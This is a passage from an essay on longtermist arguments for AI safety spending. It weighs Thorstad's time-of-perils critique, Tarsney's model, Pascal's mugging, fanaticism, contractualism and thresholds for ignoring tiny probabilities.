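Many longtermists who put the current existential risk at 15% or 20% a century still think the future is likely to be enormous if humanity survives this period. These views are consistent if the danger is temporary. According to the time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, existential risk is high now because people have acquired destructive technology before learning to manage it, but it will fall to a very low level if they survive the next few centuries.

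In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calculates the value of an action that removes a tenth of this century's risk, assuming a 20% risk in each dangerous century. If every later century were equally dangerous, the action would be worth a tenth of a century of human life. If the danger lasts two centuries in all and the risk then drops to 0.01% a century, the action is worth 160 centuries. This gain depends heavily on how long the danger lasts and how low the risk then falls. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the value falls to three centuries, because humanity will probably not reach safety even with the action. If the period lasts only two centuries but the later risk is 1% a century, the action is worth 1.6 centuries.

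If the superforecasters' estimate of total risk is right, the expected future stays long even if the danger lasts for many centuries. At 1.3% a century, humanity has about an 89% chance of surviving nine more dangerous centuries after this one. If the risk then fell to 0.01% a century, the expected future would be about 8,900 centuries. With a starting risk of 20% a century, it would be about 1,300.

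Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Ord hopes that humanity will grow more prudent, patient and united, but Thorstad answers that even perfect unity would have a limited effect. India and China each contain more than 15% of the world's people, so a government that cared about everyone would have less than seven times as much reason to prevent extinction as the Indian and Chinese governments have now. For the United States, with about 4%, the factor is about 25. Both factors are much smaller than the change the hypothesis requires.

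Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a society that allocates its resources well will spend more on safety and eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad points out that the risk in Aschenbrenner's model comes from consumption, while the dangers that worry people most come from technology. Countries also have little reason to pay for safety that benefits everyone else, so they may never spend as much as is optimal in the model.

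He deliberately leaves aside the argument that AI itself could end the time of perils by managing every other danger for humanity. This version matters most for AI safety. If it is right, getting AI right would secure a very long future, and the residual would be far larger than the figures for constant risk. But the argument is hard to reconcile with some of the reasons for a low forecast, because a forecaster who doubts that AI could ever reach and kill everyone should probably also doubt that it could protect everyone from every other danger for a million years.

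A weaker claim, which assumes much less, is that the danger from AI may come mostly once, when people first build very capable systems. If that danger disappears after 2100 and the other risks the superforecasters estimated continue at about 0.8% a century, the expected future grows from 77 centuries to 125, which is a useful gain but far from an astronomical one.

### Replies to Thorstad

Mathers (2025) asked, in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, whether any leading longtermist or organisation had published a proper answer. One reply was that Greaves and MacAskill had already met the challenge with asteroid monitoring, where scientists can measure both the danger and the effect of spending. But they estimate that $100 spent on finding the remaining large asteroids saves 0.3 lives if there are 10¹⁸ future lives, while the same money spent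 on bed nets saves 0.025, so asteroid monitoring does better only if the future holds more than about 80 quadrillion lives. Their AI example needs only about 25 billion people in all, including those alive today, but it relies on a guess about how effective the spending would be.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) offers a more general reply in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. He supposes a 10% chance that humanity could reach a state with almost no existential risk, and a 10% chance that no other disaster would destroy it first. Together these divide the value of preventing extinction by 100, which makes no practical difference if the future could contain 10³⁰ lives or more. He treats falling birth rates the same way, since even a 1% chance that people fill the space available to them makes the expected number of future lives enormous.

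He is right that a calculation using one fixed level of risk can be badly misleading. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 1.3% a century forever and thinks there is a 1% chance that it will quickly fall to one in a million. The likely case contributes 76 expected centuries and the unlikely one contributes 10,000. Thorstad's figures apply if a particular pessimistic model is true. They don't establish that the average across models is small unless the optimistic models deserve almost no weight.

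The problem with this reply is that more than 99% of the value in the example comes from a possibility that the person thinks is 99% likely to be false. A larger imagined future could dominate the sum even if it were less likely. Bentham's Bulldog goes on to argue that even 10⁵² is too low, because there is some chance of infinite value. At that point the argument no longer depends on any evidence about AI, asteroids or birth rates.

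### How quickly does influence fade?

A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another critique of Thorstad, thought Thorstad paid too little attention to uncertainty about which model is right, and recommended the philosopher Christian Tarsney's work as much better on this point. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2022) asks whether the value of the far future grows faster than people's ability to predictably influence it fades.

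He compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is a global health programme that provides 10,000 years of healthy life. The other slightly raises the chance, by an amount p, that an intelligent civilisation exists a thousand years from now. The benefit lasts until some later event makes the earlier success irrelevant. Humanity might die out anyway, or, in the world where it had already died out, another intelligent species might evolve or arrive to take its place. If such events happen at a constant yearly rate r, the chance that the original difference still matters after t years is e^(−rt). The value of the safety spending is

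p × ∫ (value of civilisation in year t) × e^(−rt) dt,

where the integral adds up every year from the end of that first thousand years until the universe can no longer support life.

Tarsney deliberately chooses a tiny value for p, the amount by which spending a million dollars raises humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years. He supposes that if all of humanity worked only on survival throughout that period, it could raise this chance by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so he sets p at 2 in 100 trillion.

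The result then depends on whether people settle other stars. If civilisation stays on Earth, the model assumes it produces 6 billion years of healthy life annually, and the safety spending beats the health programme only if r is below 0.000000012 a year, or about one event in 83 million years. In the other version, people start settling the stars after a thousand years, spreading in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people around each star. The number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time, and the safety spending beats the health programme if r is below 0.000135 a year.

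The superforecasters' estimate of total extinction risk works out at about 0.00013 a year. If that rate lasted, the longtermist option and the health programme would be nearly tied in Tarsney's space model. Thorstad reran the model on the assumption that each colony needs a thousand years to fill up before its people move on, which slows expansion to five light years every thousand years. The annual risk at which the two options tie then drops to 0.0000145, and at Tarsney's original threshold the health programme is about 500 times better.

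Tarsney proposes minimum probabilities, because he doesn't think anyone should settle the matter with single best guesses. He thinks it would be overconfident to go below these two: one in 1,000 that humanity settles space, and one in 1,000 that r is then no more than one in a million a year. These alone make the safety spending worth about 47 times as much as the health programme. Adding a one in a million chance that settlers use nearly all the energy of each star to run the equivalent of 10²⁵ happy human lives at a time raises the ratio above 100 billion.

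So the longtermist option wins easily on expected value, but Tarsney is uneasy that its advantage may come from a chain of assumptions with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. He also says that a more optimistic person could reasonably put the figure at 10⁻⁸ or more. Even if the calculation is right, whether anyone should act on such probabilities is a separate question.

Much of the difference between those two figures comes from p, which doesn't depend on the size of the future. In the charity example at the superforecasters' risk, $1 million lowers the chance of extinction by about 4 in a billion, about 190,000 times Tarsney's figure. With that p, and counting from now instead of a thousand years from now, AI safety beats the health programme on an Earth with a steady population as long as r is below about 0.2% a year. The superforecasters' total is well under that, so the argument doesn't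 depend on space settlement or digital minds. With Tarsney's p and the same r, AI safety falls short by a factor of about 10,000 if humanity stays on Earth, and can win only if the vast futures are counted. So how far the longtermist residual relies on remote possibilities depends heavily on how much risk a dollar of AI safety research removes, which nobody has measured.

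## Is it fanatical to fund AI safety mainly for the sake of the long future?

If the superforecasters are right about the risk, most of the case for a large AI safety budget rests on people who do not exist yet. Many critics distrust this kind of case because they think it justifies spending by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous value, as in the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. Philosophers discuss the same worry under the name of fanaticism, the view that any certain good is worth less than a tiny chance of some sufficiently large good.

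### The mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, introduced the case in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill an unimaginable number of people unless he gets it. The threat is almost certainly empty. But it takes only a few symbols to name a number with more digits than there are atoms in the universe, so the stranger can raise the number of deaths he threatens much faster than the threat becomes less believable. Anyone who decides only by multiplying probability by value should therefore pay him.

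Yudkowsky feared that an AI built to reason this way would let such threats override everything else. He would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than hand over the money, but he could not satisfactorily explain why.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the case into a dialogue with Blaise Pascal, the mathematician who argued that a chance of infinite reward in heaven justified belief in God. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for his wallet. The money in it is worth one happy day to Pascal, who thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word. Pascal hands over the wallet because he expects to gain about 100 happy days on average and lose only one.

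Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* shows that the mugging doesn't need magic. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that buying the stranger a pint will keep a vaccine factory open and save humanity from a secret plague. The descendant gives this a one in a quadrillion chance. Using published estimates of 10 quadrillion future lives, he calculates that the pint saves ten lives in expectation. He then remembers that something else will probably destroy humanity later, which cuts the figure to a tenth of a life, but that is still well worth the price of a pint. The stranger also warns him that every choice, even his route to the shops, slightly changes the risk of extinction, so he will never be free of these calculations.

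### What the critics charge

In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, aims the charge of fanaticism at warnings about AI. He calls the main claims of AI pessimists "rank speculation" and thinks equally plausible stories support the opposite conclusion. For example, AI might bring about a utopia, in which case people should build it as soon as possible. He also says that institutes devoted to AI safety have achieved almost nothing.

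Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, makes a broader charge in *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"*, calling the movement "a disturbing secular religion" that justifies the social preferences of elites. The essay opens with a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, that climate change will not be an existential risk unless warming runs away. The complaint here is that longtermists might neglect a disaster that kills or impoverishes huge numbers of people because it does not threaten humanity's long-term potential.

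Others fear that longtermism could justify doing harm. The discussion *Is existential risk a useless category?* quotes Haggstrom on Bostrom's conclusion that a minuscule cut in existential risk can matter more than a million lives. Haggstrom found it hard to fault Bostrom's reasoning. If the conclusion is right, and nothing else limits what people may do, it would justify killing a million people to achieve that cut.

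Defenders reply that few longtermists think the good of the long future overrides every other moral limit on what people may do. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* points out that Torres quoted Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk should be the first four priorities, but left out the opening words, which restrict the claim to standard utilitarians. In *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, Haydn Belfield concedes that many of the criticisms of Bostrom succeed, but argues that later versions of longtermism, such as Ord's, avoid them.

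The charge of Pascal's mugging is hardest to rebut when applied to Bostrom's own arithmetic. *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response* (Wiblin 2015) argued that the charge ignores why people work on AI safety. A reader replied with a passage from the New Yorker's profile of Bostrom. Given a 1% chance of a future with trillions of digital minds, Bostrom reckoned that lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of 1% would be worth vastly more than a billion present lives. The chance that such an action succeeds and the vast future follows is 1 in 10 sextillion, a million times smaller than the chance Pascal gave the mugger of keeping his promise.

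Few people who work on AI safety argue this way. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* rejects such arguments about the long future because, it argues, people can reason reasonably well about chances of 1 in 10,000 but get confused by chances of 1 in a billion. It also rejects using the comparison with Pascal's wager to dismiss all work on existential risk.

### Three different probabilities

The charge of fanaticism can be about the probability that the catastrophe happens, that someone's money prevents it, or that the future is vast. These probabilities differ by many orders of magnitude.

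Even on the superforecasters' estimate, the catastrophe is not a remote possibility by the standards of ordinary safety policy. Shulman and Thornley cite about 41,000 road deaths a year in the United States, which gives each of its 330 million people about a 0.12% chance of dying on the roads in a decade. Nobody thinks it is fanatical to use seat belts against a risk of that size. The superforecasters' forecast for extinction from AI, assuming a constant rate, gives each person a 0.05% chance of dying that way in the same period. Over the rest of the century, the chance is about 0.9% for the roads at the current rate and 0.38% for AI.

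Whether funding AI safety is fanatical depends on the probability that it makes a difference, which can be tiny even if catastrophe is likely. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, imagines that God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell. A stranger offers to fix the result in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the offer is obviously a mugging because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

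That probability is tiny for a single donor. The table uses the charity example, in which $1 billion removes one thousandth of the risk, and assumes that the reduction is proportional to the amount given.

| Amount spent | Chance of preventing extinction, if the risk is 0.38% | If the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 in 26 billion | 1 in 1 billion |
| $1 million | 1 in 263 million | 1 in 10 million |
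| $1 billion | 1 in 263,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A donor who gives $1 million to AI safety has far less than a one in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe, even if the risk is as high as Ord believes. At a 10% risk, her donation saves 800 present lives in expectation, but only through a 1 in 10 million chance of saving 8 billion. So if acting on such a small chance is fanatical, it is fanatical even for a donor who cares only about people alive today.

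Thornley thinks that an individual's chance of preventing a catastrophe is high enough that acting on it is not fanatical, because most of his readers are within about four introductions of a president or the head of an AI company. That is weak evidence, since being able to reach powerful people does not show that a conversation with them will prevent a catastrophe. He also accepts that people who enter the field should consider the chance that they cause a catastrophe. If a donation has 4 chances in a billion of preventing extinction and 3 in a billion of causing it, it reduces the risk of extinction by only 1 in a billion.

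The probability of a vast future is the only one of the three specific to longtermism. It lowers the chance of success further, by an amount that depends on how vast the future has to be. In the charity example, at the superforecasters' risk, AI safety needed a 3% chance of a steady population to compete with bed nets. For a gift of $1 million, the chance of preventing extinction and getting that future is about 1 in 9 billion, mostly because the gift is small. If the gift is worthwhile only when people settle the galaxy, and that has a 0.01% chance, the chance of success falls to 1 in 2.6 trillion. This is still about 4,000 times the chance that the mugger keeps his promise. The most extreme chain of assumptions that troubled Tarsney has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less, which makes it at least 100 times less likely than the mugger keeping his promise.

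### Elections, aircraft and asteroids

Defenders of AI safety point out that people often act on small chances of making a difference. Wiblin (2012), in *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, put a volunteer's chance of swinging an American presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. He guessed that a talented person's chance of averting a global catastrophic risk through a lifetime of work was only 10 to 100 times lower than that. People doubt that campaigning is worth the effort, but he had never heard anyone reject it merely because it combines a low probability with a high payoff.

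In his 2015 post, Wiblin made a more optimistic estimate for AI. He assumed a 10% chance of superintelligence within 100 years and a 30% chance that earlier and harder work could solve the safety problem. A team of five people working on it throughout their careers would supply 1% of that 30%. Together they would have a 0.03% chance of making the difference, or 0.006% (about 1 in 17,000) each.

Wiblin's estimate needs updating because he assumed that five people would increase the field's effort by 20%. By 2022, about 400 people worked on AI alignment, so five more would have added about 1%. If each person's effect shrinks in proportion, and the removable risk is 0.38% instead of Wiblin's 3%, one career has about a 1 in 2 million chance of preventing extinction. That chance is within his range for election volunteers, but it implies that one career achieves as much as $125 million in the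 charity example. If a career costs $5 million and is only as effective as other spending in that example, the chance is 1 in 53 million.

The comparison with voting is imperfect even where the probabilities match. Past margins and opinion polls help us estimate how likely one vote is to decide an election, but nobody has measured how much one safety researcher changes the risk from AI. Research meant to make AI safe might also make it more dangerous, whereas a vote can't help the candidate it opposes. And as an electorate grows, the chance of casting the deciding vote falls roughly as fast as the number of people affected rises, whereas the mugger in Pascal's mugging can raise the stakes without limit.

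Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, extends the reply to safety engineering. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and these failures cause fatal crashes in fewer than one in a million flights. Airlines still train pilots to land on the remaining engine, and pilots plan before each flight for an engine failing at take-off. Lewis therefore suggests one in a million as a very cautious threshold above which people shouldn't dismiss a project merely because its chance is small, although it may still be a poor use of money. He complains that he has heard people describe work on a 1 in 1,000 risk as falling for Pascal's wager.

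He is right about risks of that size. But airlines operate millions of flights a year, so a rule that prevents one crash in every 10 million flights will almost certainly save some passengers eventually. AI can cause human extinction at most once, so if the risk is 0.38%, there is only a 1 in 263 chance that the field's work prevents extinction, even if everyone in it succeeds completely.

Asteroid defence, another of Lewis's examples, is a closer match. He puts the chance of a collision that would devastate the planet at between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million a century, thousands of times lower than the superforecasters' estimate for AI. Anyone who thinks governments should look for such asteroids can't object to AI safety just because the risk is small, though they can object that the evidence is weaker, since astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their paths.

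Commenters under Lewis's post pressed this objection. One argued that even a one in a trillion chance could justify action if it came from a well-tested model, but that a guess should carry much less weight. Another described multiplying five rough estimates, each uncertain by a factor of ten, to find the odds that a year of AI safety research would prevent a catastrophe. If all five are too high by that factor, the answer is too high by a factor of 100,000. If the errors are independent, the answer is typically off by a factor of more than 100. Lewis accepted this as a reason to lower the estimate, perhaps by orders of magnitude, but thought people should then act on the lower number. This seems right, since doubt about an estimate does not show that the true value is zero.

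Lewis acknowledges another problem with his threshold, which is that whether a risk falls below it depends on how we divide the risk up. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* points out that a 1 in 100 risk each century is also a 1 in 5.2 billion risk each minute. The same problem arises for donations. If the risk is 0.38%, a $1 million gift has less than a one in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe, but 263 such gifts together reach the threshold. Wiblin thought it would be strange to advise each member of a group to refuse a project while advising the group to accept it. Lewis settled for asking whether the chance exceeds one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it.

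Several readers of Thornley's post *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* considered the effect of a group rather than of one person. One noted that the debate is often about what a government or society should do, and another that many small contributions can add up to a large change in the risk. These points defend public programmes, and donors who see themselves as part of a common effort, but only if the field as a whole has a substantial effect on the risk.

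### Can a 1% chance rescue every assumption?

Greaves and MacAskill reply similarly to the charge of fanaticism. In a passage that Thorstad quotes in his Reflective Altruism blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), they note that cycling 35 miles carries a one in a million risk of death, and that wearing a helmet to reduce it isn't fanatical. They estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is ten times the cyclist's risk of death.

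Thorstad replies that the case for longtermism often needs several other unlikely claims to be true, including the time of perils hypothesis and an enormous future population. When critics doubt one of these claims, longtermists often answer, as Bentham's Bulldog did, that even a 1% chance of it is enough. Thorstad calls this the nontrivial probability gambit and objects that each use sharply lowers the overall probability. For example, if three independent claims each have a 1% chance of being true, the 1 in 100,000 chance falls to 1 in 100 billion.

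He also denies that a claim deserves a 1% chance just because someone has stated it. He invents a future in which everyone must listen to Christmas carols forever, and says he would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. There are countless such stories, and since they contradict one another, most must be extremely unlikely.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad was treating his own starting assumptions as the default. Chappell finds it plausible that humanity will become much safer if it survives the next few centuries, and very implausible that anyone could rule out that humans will settle other stars within two millennia. He adds that people insure their homes against fires they don't expect. But insurers have long records of house fires, and no comparable record exists of civilisations that became safe.

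Thorstad's objection is much stronger against astronomical estimates than against modest ones, such as the estimate of 770 billion future people based on the superforecasters' total risk and a steady population. That estimate assumes that births will recover, but not that risk will fall or that people will leave the Earth.

### An argument that would justify too much

Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't use the argument from future generations, even if it makes no mistake about small probabilities. Many citizens reject its premise that losing future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. The argument would also justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, which goes beyond the extra safety spending its supporters want.

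Longtermist reasoning can justify spending far too much on a small cut in risk. At $7 million a life, ignoring delay, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth about $2.3 billion to living Americans. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 100 trillion future lives is 12,500 times the present world population. If Americans remain the same share of the world population, and future Americans count equally, the same cut is worth about $29 trillion. A government that followed this reasoning would spend nearly a year's national income on it.

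Shulman and Thornley would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis and add only what citizens would pay for moral reasons, which they call altruistic willingness to pay. In their example, each American would pay $5 a year, for a total of $1.65 billion a year. Spending 1% of GDP this way would require about $940 a year from each person.

The proposal draws on work by the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argue that people lose something when a policy violates their moral commitments. The proposal has some precedents in American law. When the Justice Department assessed a rule for prisons, it counted what people would pay to prevent rape, and a federal appeals court struck down a method of valuing environmental damage that ignored the value people place on wilderness they may never visit.

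One objection is that altruism cancels out in cost-benefit analysis, because people who care about others' benefits also care about others' costs. Shulman and Thornley reply that future people won't pay for refuges built today, so they bear no cost that would offset their benefit. Another objection is that charities should handle moral causes. But many citizens may be willing to contribute only if they know that others will too, and taxes can guarantee that others contribute.

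Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. This suggests that longtermists could persuade many people, but it doesn't show how much those people would pay, since respondents could agree without spending anything. A survey of willingness to pay might also be as sensitive to its wording as the public's estimates of existential risk were.

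Ord rejected the claim that longtermism goes too far. He pointed out that many moral views treat extinction as especially bad without valuing trillions of possible lives. For example, someone might feel bound not to break a chain of 10,000 generations. Valuing people equally whenever they live also doesn't require unlimited sacrifice, just as valuing them equally wherever they are born doesn't. A longtermist can believe in limits on what governments may demand, and can also consider what voters will accept. Ord proposed raising world spending on reducing existential risk at least a hundredfold, until it exceeded spending on ice cream, and perhaps eventually to 1% of world output. He thought this was close to Shulman and Thornley's figure of $400 billion, which is about 2% of one year's American GDP.

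Thornley answered that the overshoot argument is about one line of reasoning, which starts from the enormous expected number of good future lives. He agreed that other longtermist arguments don't overshoot, but objected that a government can't use them to work out how much risk each $1 billion must remove. He also noted that the $400 billion covers ten years. That is about 0.2% of American GDP a year, a fifth of Ord's longer-term target as a share of output.

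Ord is right that longtermists can accept limits, but Thornley's demand for a clear standard matters more when the risk is low. At Ord's 10% risk, a government that counts only living citizens has reason to spend heavily on AI safety, so it often doesn't need to decide how much future generations matter. At a 0.38% risk, most of the budget depends on that decision, and a comparison with ice cream can't establish how much citizens should pay for the sake of future generations.

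### What each person could complain of

Some moral theories have built-in limits on sacrifice. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed contractualism, which holds that an act is right if it is permitted by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of how it affects them. Contractualists compare these objections one at a time instead of adding them up, so even a large number of headaches cannot outweigh one death.

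Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, argues that contractualists should largely reject longtermism. She grants that future people have complaints as strong as those of people alive today, and she leaves aside questions about how many people will exist. In her main example, 100 million people each have a 0.005% chance of developing a fatal disease, and an inexpensive pill would remove the risk. Arthur already has the disease, and an expensive treatment would almost certainly cure him. There is only enough money for the pills or the treatment. The pills would save 5,000 people in expectation, but they would spare each person only a tiny risk, while Arthur faces near-certain death without treatment. If the strength of a complaint depends on a person's prospects before the outcome is known, Arthur's is by far the strongest, so contractualism favours treating him.

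Some contractualists look instead at the people whom a policy would actually save, whoever they turn out to be. If each person's risk is independent of the others', about 5,000 people will die without the pill, and their complaints are enough for this view to favour the group. But the risks that concern longtermists are not independent, because an AI catastrophe or an asteroid strike either kills a great many people together or doesn't happen. If the example is changed so that either all 100 million die or nobody does, the pill almost certainly saves no one. Each complaint then shrinks by 99.995%, and the view favours Arthur again.

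Curran acknowledges that this reasoning has an uncomfortable implication. She imagines a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing all 10 million people in a city. That probability happens to match the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI in a decade. Engineers could protect the city, but only by using the money needed to save Donald, a dying patient. The theory seems to favour saving Donald, although most people think governments should prepare for such disasters.

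She first replies that a programme protecting many cities from many hazards will probably save lives somewhere eventually, even if no single project is likely to. She thinks catastrophic risks differ because each project changes the probability so little that a programme would need an impossible number of them. She also replies that engineers know how to protect people from many natural disasters, and the chance of needing that protection grows over time, whereas efforts against catastrophic risks are unlikely to succeed mainly because people can't control the far future.

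Neither reply is complete, as Curran partly accepts. A disaster programme with a 70% chance of saving lives seems clearly worthwhile, but strict contractualism still favours saving one person from certain death. A useless project could also gain approval by joining a successful programme. Curran suggests that adding similar complaints together, to some extent, might help with the 70% case.

AI safety doesn't fit neatly into her distinction. If the superforecasters are right, the chance of preventing extinction is low partly because the catastrophe is unlikely, as with the volcano, and partly because nobody knows how well safety research works. If the danger comes mainly when people first build very capable systems, waiting longer won't give the research more chances to save lives.

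Her argument also counts against spending on AI safety for the sake of people alive today. The $10 billion programme that removes 2.1% of the decade's risk lowers each living person's chance of death by about 1 in 95,000. It passes the government's test only because officials add up 330 million small benefits, which contractualism forbids. Even if the risk of extinction were 10% and a programme halved it, lowering each person's chance of death by five percentage points, a strict contractualist would still have to spend the money on curing Arthur.

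## Does the longtermist case survive if tiny probabilities are ignored?

A strict contractualist refuses to add up small benefits to many people. Many others will add them up but doubt that an extremely small chance should count, whatever the outcome. Whether this doubt defeats the longtermist case for AI safety depends on how small a chance must be before people may ignore it, and on whose chance they measure.

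To compare the theories, suppose a public programme lowers the risk of extinction from AI by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000, and a single donor's gift lowers it by 1 in 100 million. If the risk is the superforecasters' 0.38%, and $1 billion removes a thousandth of it as in the charity example, the programme costs about $26 billion and the gift about $2.6 million, so 10,000 such gifts would pay for the programme.

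Both save present lives at about $33,000 each in expectation, so neither matches the global health charities' $5,000 unless future people count. If 770 billion people would follow, as they would with a steady population and the superforecasters' estimate of total risk, both beat the charities easily. The gift saves about 7,800 lives in expectation, while the charities would save about 530 with the same money. (As before, this is a harsh standard for a public programme.)

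Anyone who maximises expected value must treat the programme and the gift alike, because the gift achieves a ten-thousandth as much for a ten-thousandth of the price. Someone who ignores tiny chances might fund the programme but refuse the gift.

### How sensible trades lead to fanaticism

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, gives the standard definition. Fanaticism is the claim that for any probability ε above zero, however tiny, and any finite value v, there is some finite value V so large that

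a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain.

The donor can reject fanaticism, the view that no chance is too small to count, and still give to AI safety. She only needs a chance of 1 in 100 million to be large enough to count.

A series of reasonable trades leads to fanaticism, which few people accept when they first hear it. Most people would give up saving one life for certain in exchange for a 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion lives. They should then accept another cut of one part in a million in the probability if the number of lives rises enough, and so on. After about 18 million trades, the chance of saving anyone falls to the donor's 1 in 100 million, and further trades can make it as low as you like. The argument needs only two premises. One is that a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for a slight fall in its probability. The other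 is transitivity, which means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) tell a similar story in which God gives someone on their deathbed a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket promises 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

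There are three ways to respond, and all of them look bad. A reckless person makes every swap, which amounts to accepting fanaticism. A timid person refuses at some point, however much the next ticket offers. For example, she might keep a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives rather than take a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives, however large. Someone with non-transitive preferences thinks each ticket is better than the one before but denies that the last is better than the first. If he thinks the last is worse, he would pay to get the first one back and then be willing to start swapping again.

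### Arguments for fanaticism, and Russell's criticism

A timid person's judgments can depend on things she can't affect. Suppose one project would create a trillion times as many happy lives as another and is a trillion times as likely to succeed. The larger project is obviously better. But suppose some people might also exist in a distant galaxy, in just the cases where the larger project would succeed. Beckstead and Thomas show that a timid person must sometimes deny that the larger project is better, because the possible people far away turn the choice into one of the swaps she refuses.

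Wilkinson has a related argument about the ancient Indus Valley. Anyone who rejects fanaticism thinks that some risky option is no better than a safe one, however large the prize. But if they have the right kind of uncertainty about how well life went in the Indus Valley thousands of years ago, the risky option gives at least as high a chance as the safe one of reaching any given level of total value, and a higher chance of reaching some levels. By stochastic dominance, a principle hardly anyone disputes, the risky option is then better. Yet if they learned exactly how well those lives had gone, they would go back to thinking it no better, whatever they learned. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

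Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, is not persuaded by these arguments, because the general rules behind them conflict with fanaticism itself. The Indus Valley argument relies on the rule that if you would judge one option no better than another whatever you learned, you should judge it no better now. Fanatics break this rule too. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each toss. If the prizes in a game like this grow fast enough, fanatics judge the game better than every one of its possible results. If one such game pays slightly more than another, a fanatic judges it better before either is played. But once she learns what it paid, whatever the amount, she would rather swap the winnings for the other game, still unplayed.

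The rule behind the distant galaxy argument has a similar problem. In its general form, it implies that nothing unaffected by a choice should change which option is better. Russell proves that this contradicts stochastic dominance if only the number of happy lives matters. Weakening the rules can repair both arguments. For example, the galaxy rule could apply only to gambles with a finite number of possible results. But Russell sees no obvious reason to accept the weaker version and reject the general one. He thinks it is too early to be confident either way, which seems right.

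Fanaticism would in any case be an awkward basis for supporting AI safety. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on weak assumptions, a reckless person prefers any chance of an infinite good to the certainty of any finite good. Wilkinson gives the example of research into computing with positronium, a form of matter expected in the far future. This research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible, so a fanatic would choose it over saving a billion lives. She might still fund AI safety, since a surviving civilisation would be best placed to look for infinite goods, but those goods would be her main reason.

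### Where to put the threshold

The simplest way to avoid all this is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, collects the thresholds people have proposed. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, a risk he thought reasonable people ignored. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death for men of 47 and 37. The philosopher Bradley Monton sets his own threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, close to the chance that a fair coin lands tails 50 times in a row, and allows other people to choose differently.

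The programme's probability equals Buffon's threshold and is 14 times Condorcet's. The gift's probability is below both thresholds but is 20 million times Monton's. So people who all ignore tiny probabilities can still disagree about whether the donor's chance of making a difference is small enough to ignore.

Nicholas Smith, who also defends ignoring small probabilities, doesn't give a numerical threshold. He argues that people may ignore them but don't have to. In the version he prefers, when a gamble has a finite number of possible results, the threshold is lower than the probability of the least likely one, so none of them is ignored. Wilkinson notes that this is compatible with fanaticism, and it gives the donor no reason to keep her money.

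Buffon's reason for his threshold is weak. A man who ignores a 1 in 10,000 risk of death every day faces a risk of about 3.6% over a year, which is a good reason to buy life insurance. Governments that put a price on a statistical life also take such risks into account. People's instincts about small chances are unreliable too. Wilkinson cites a study in which many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

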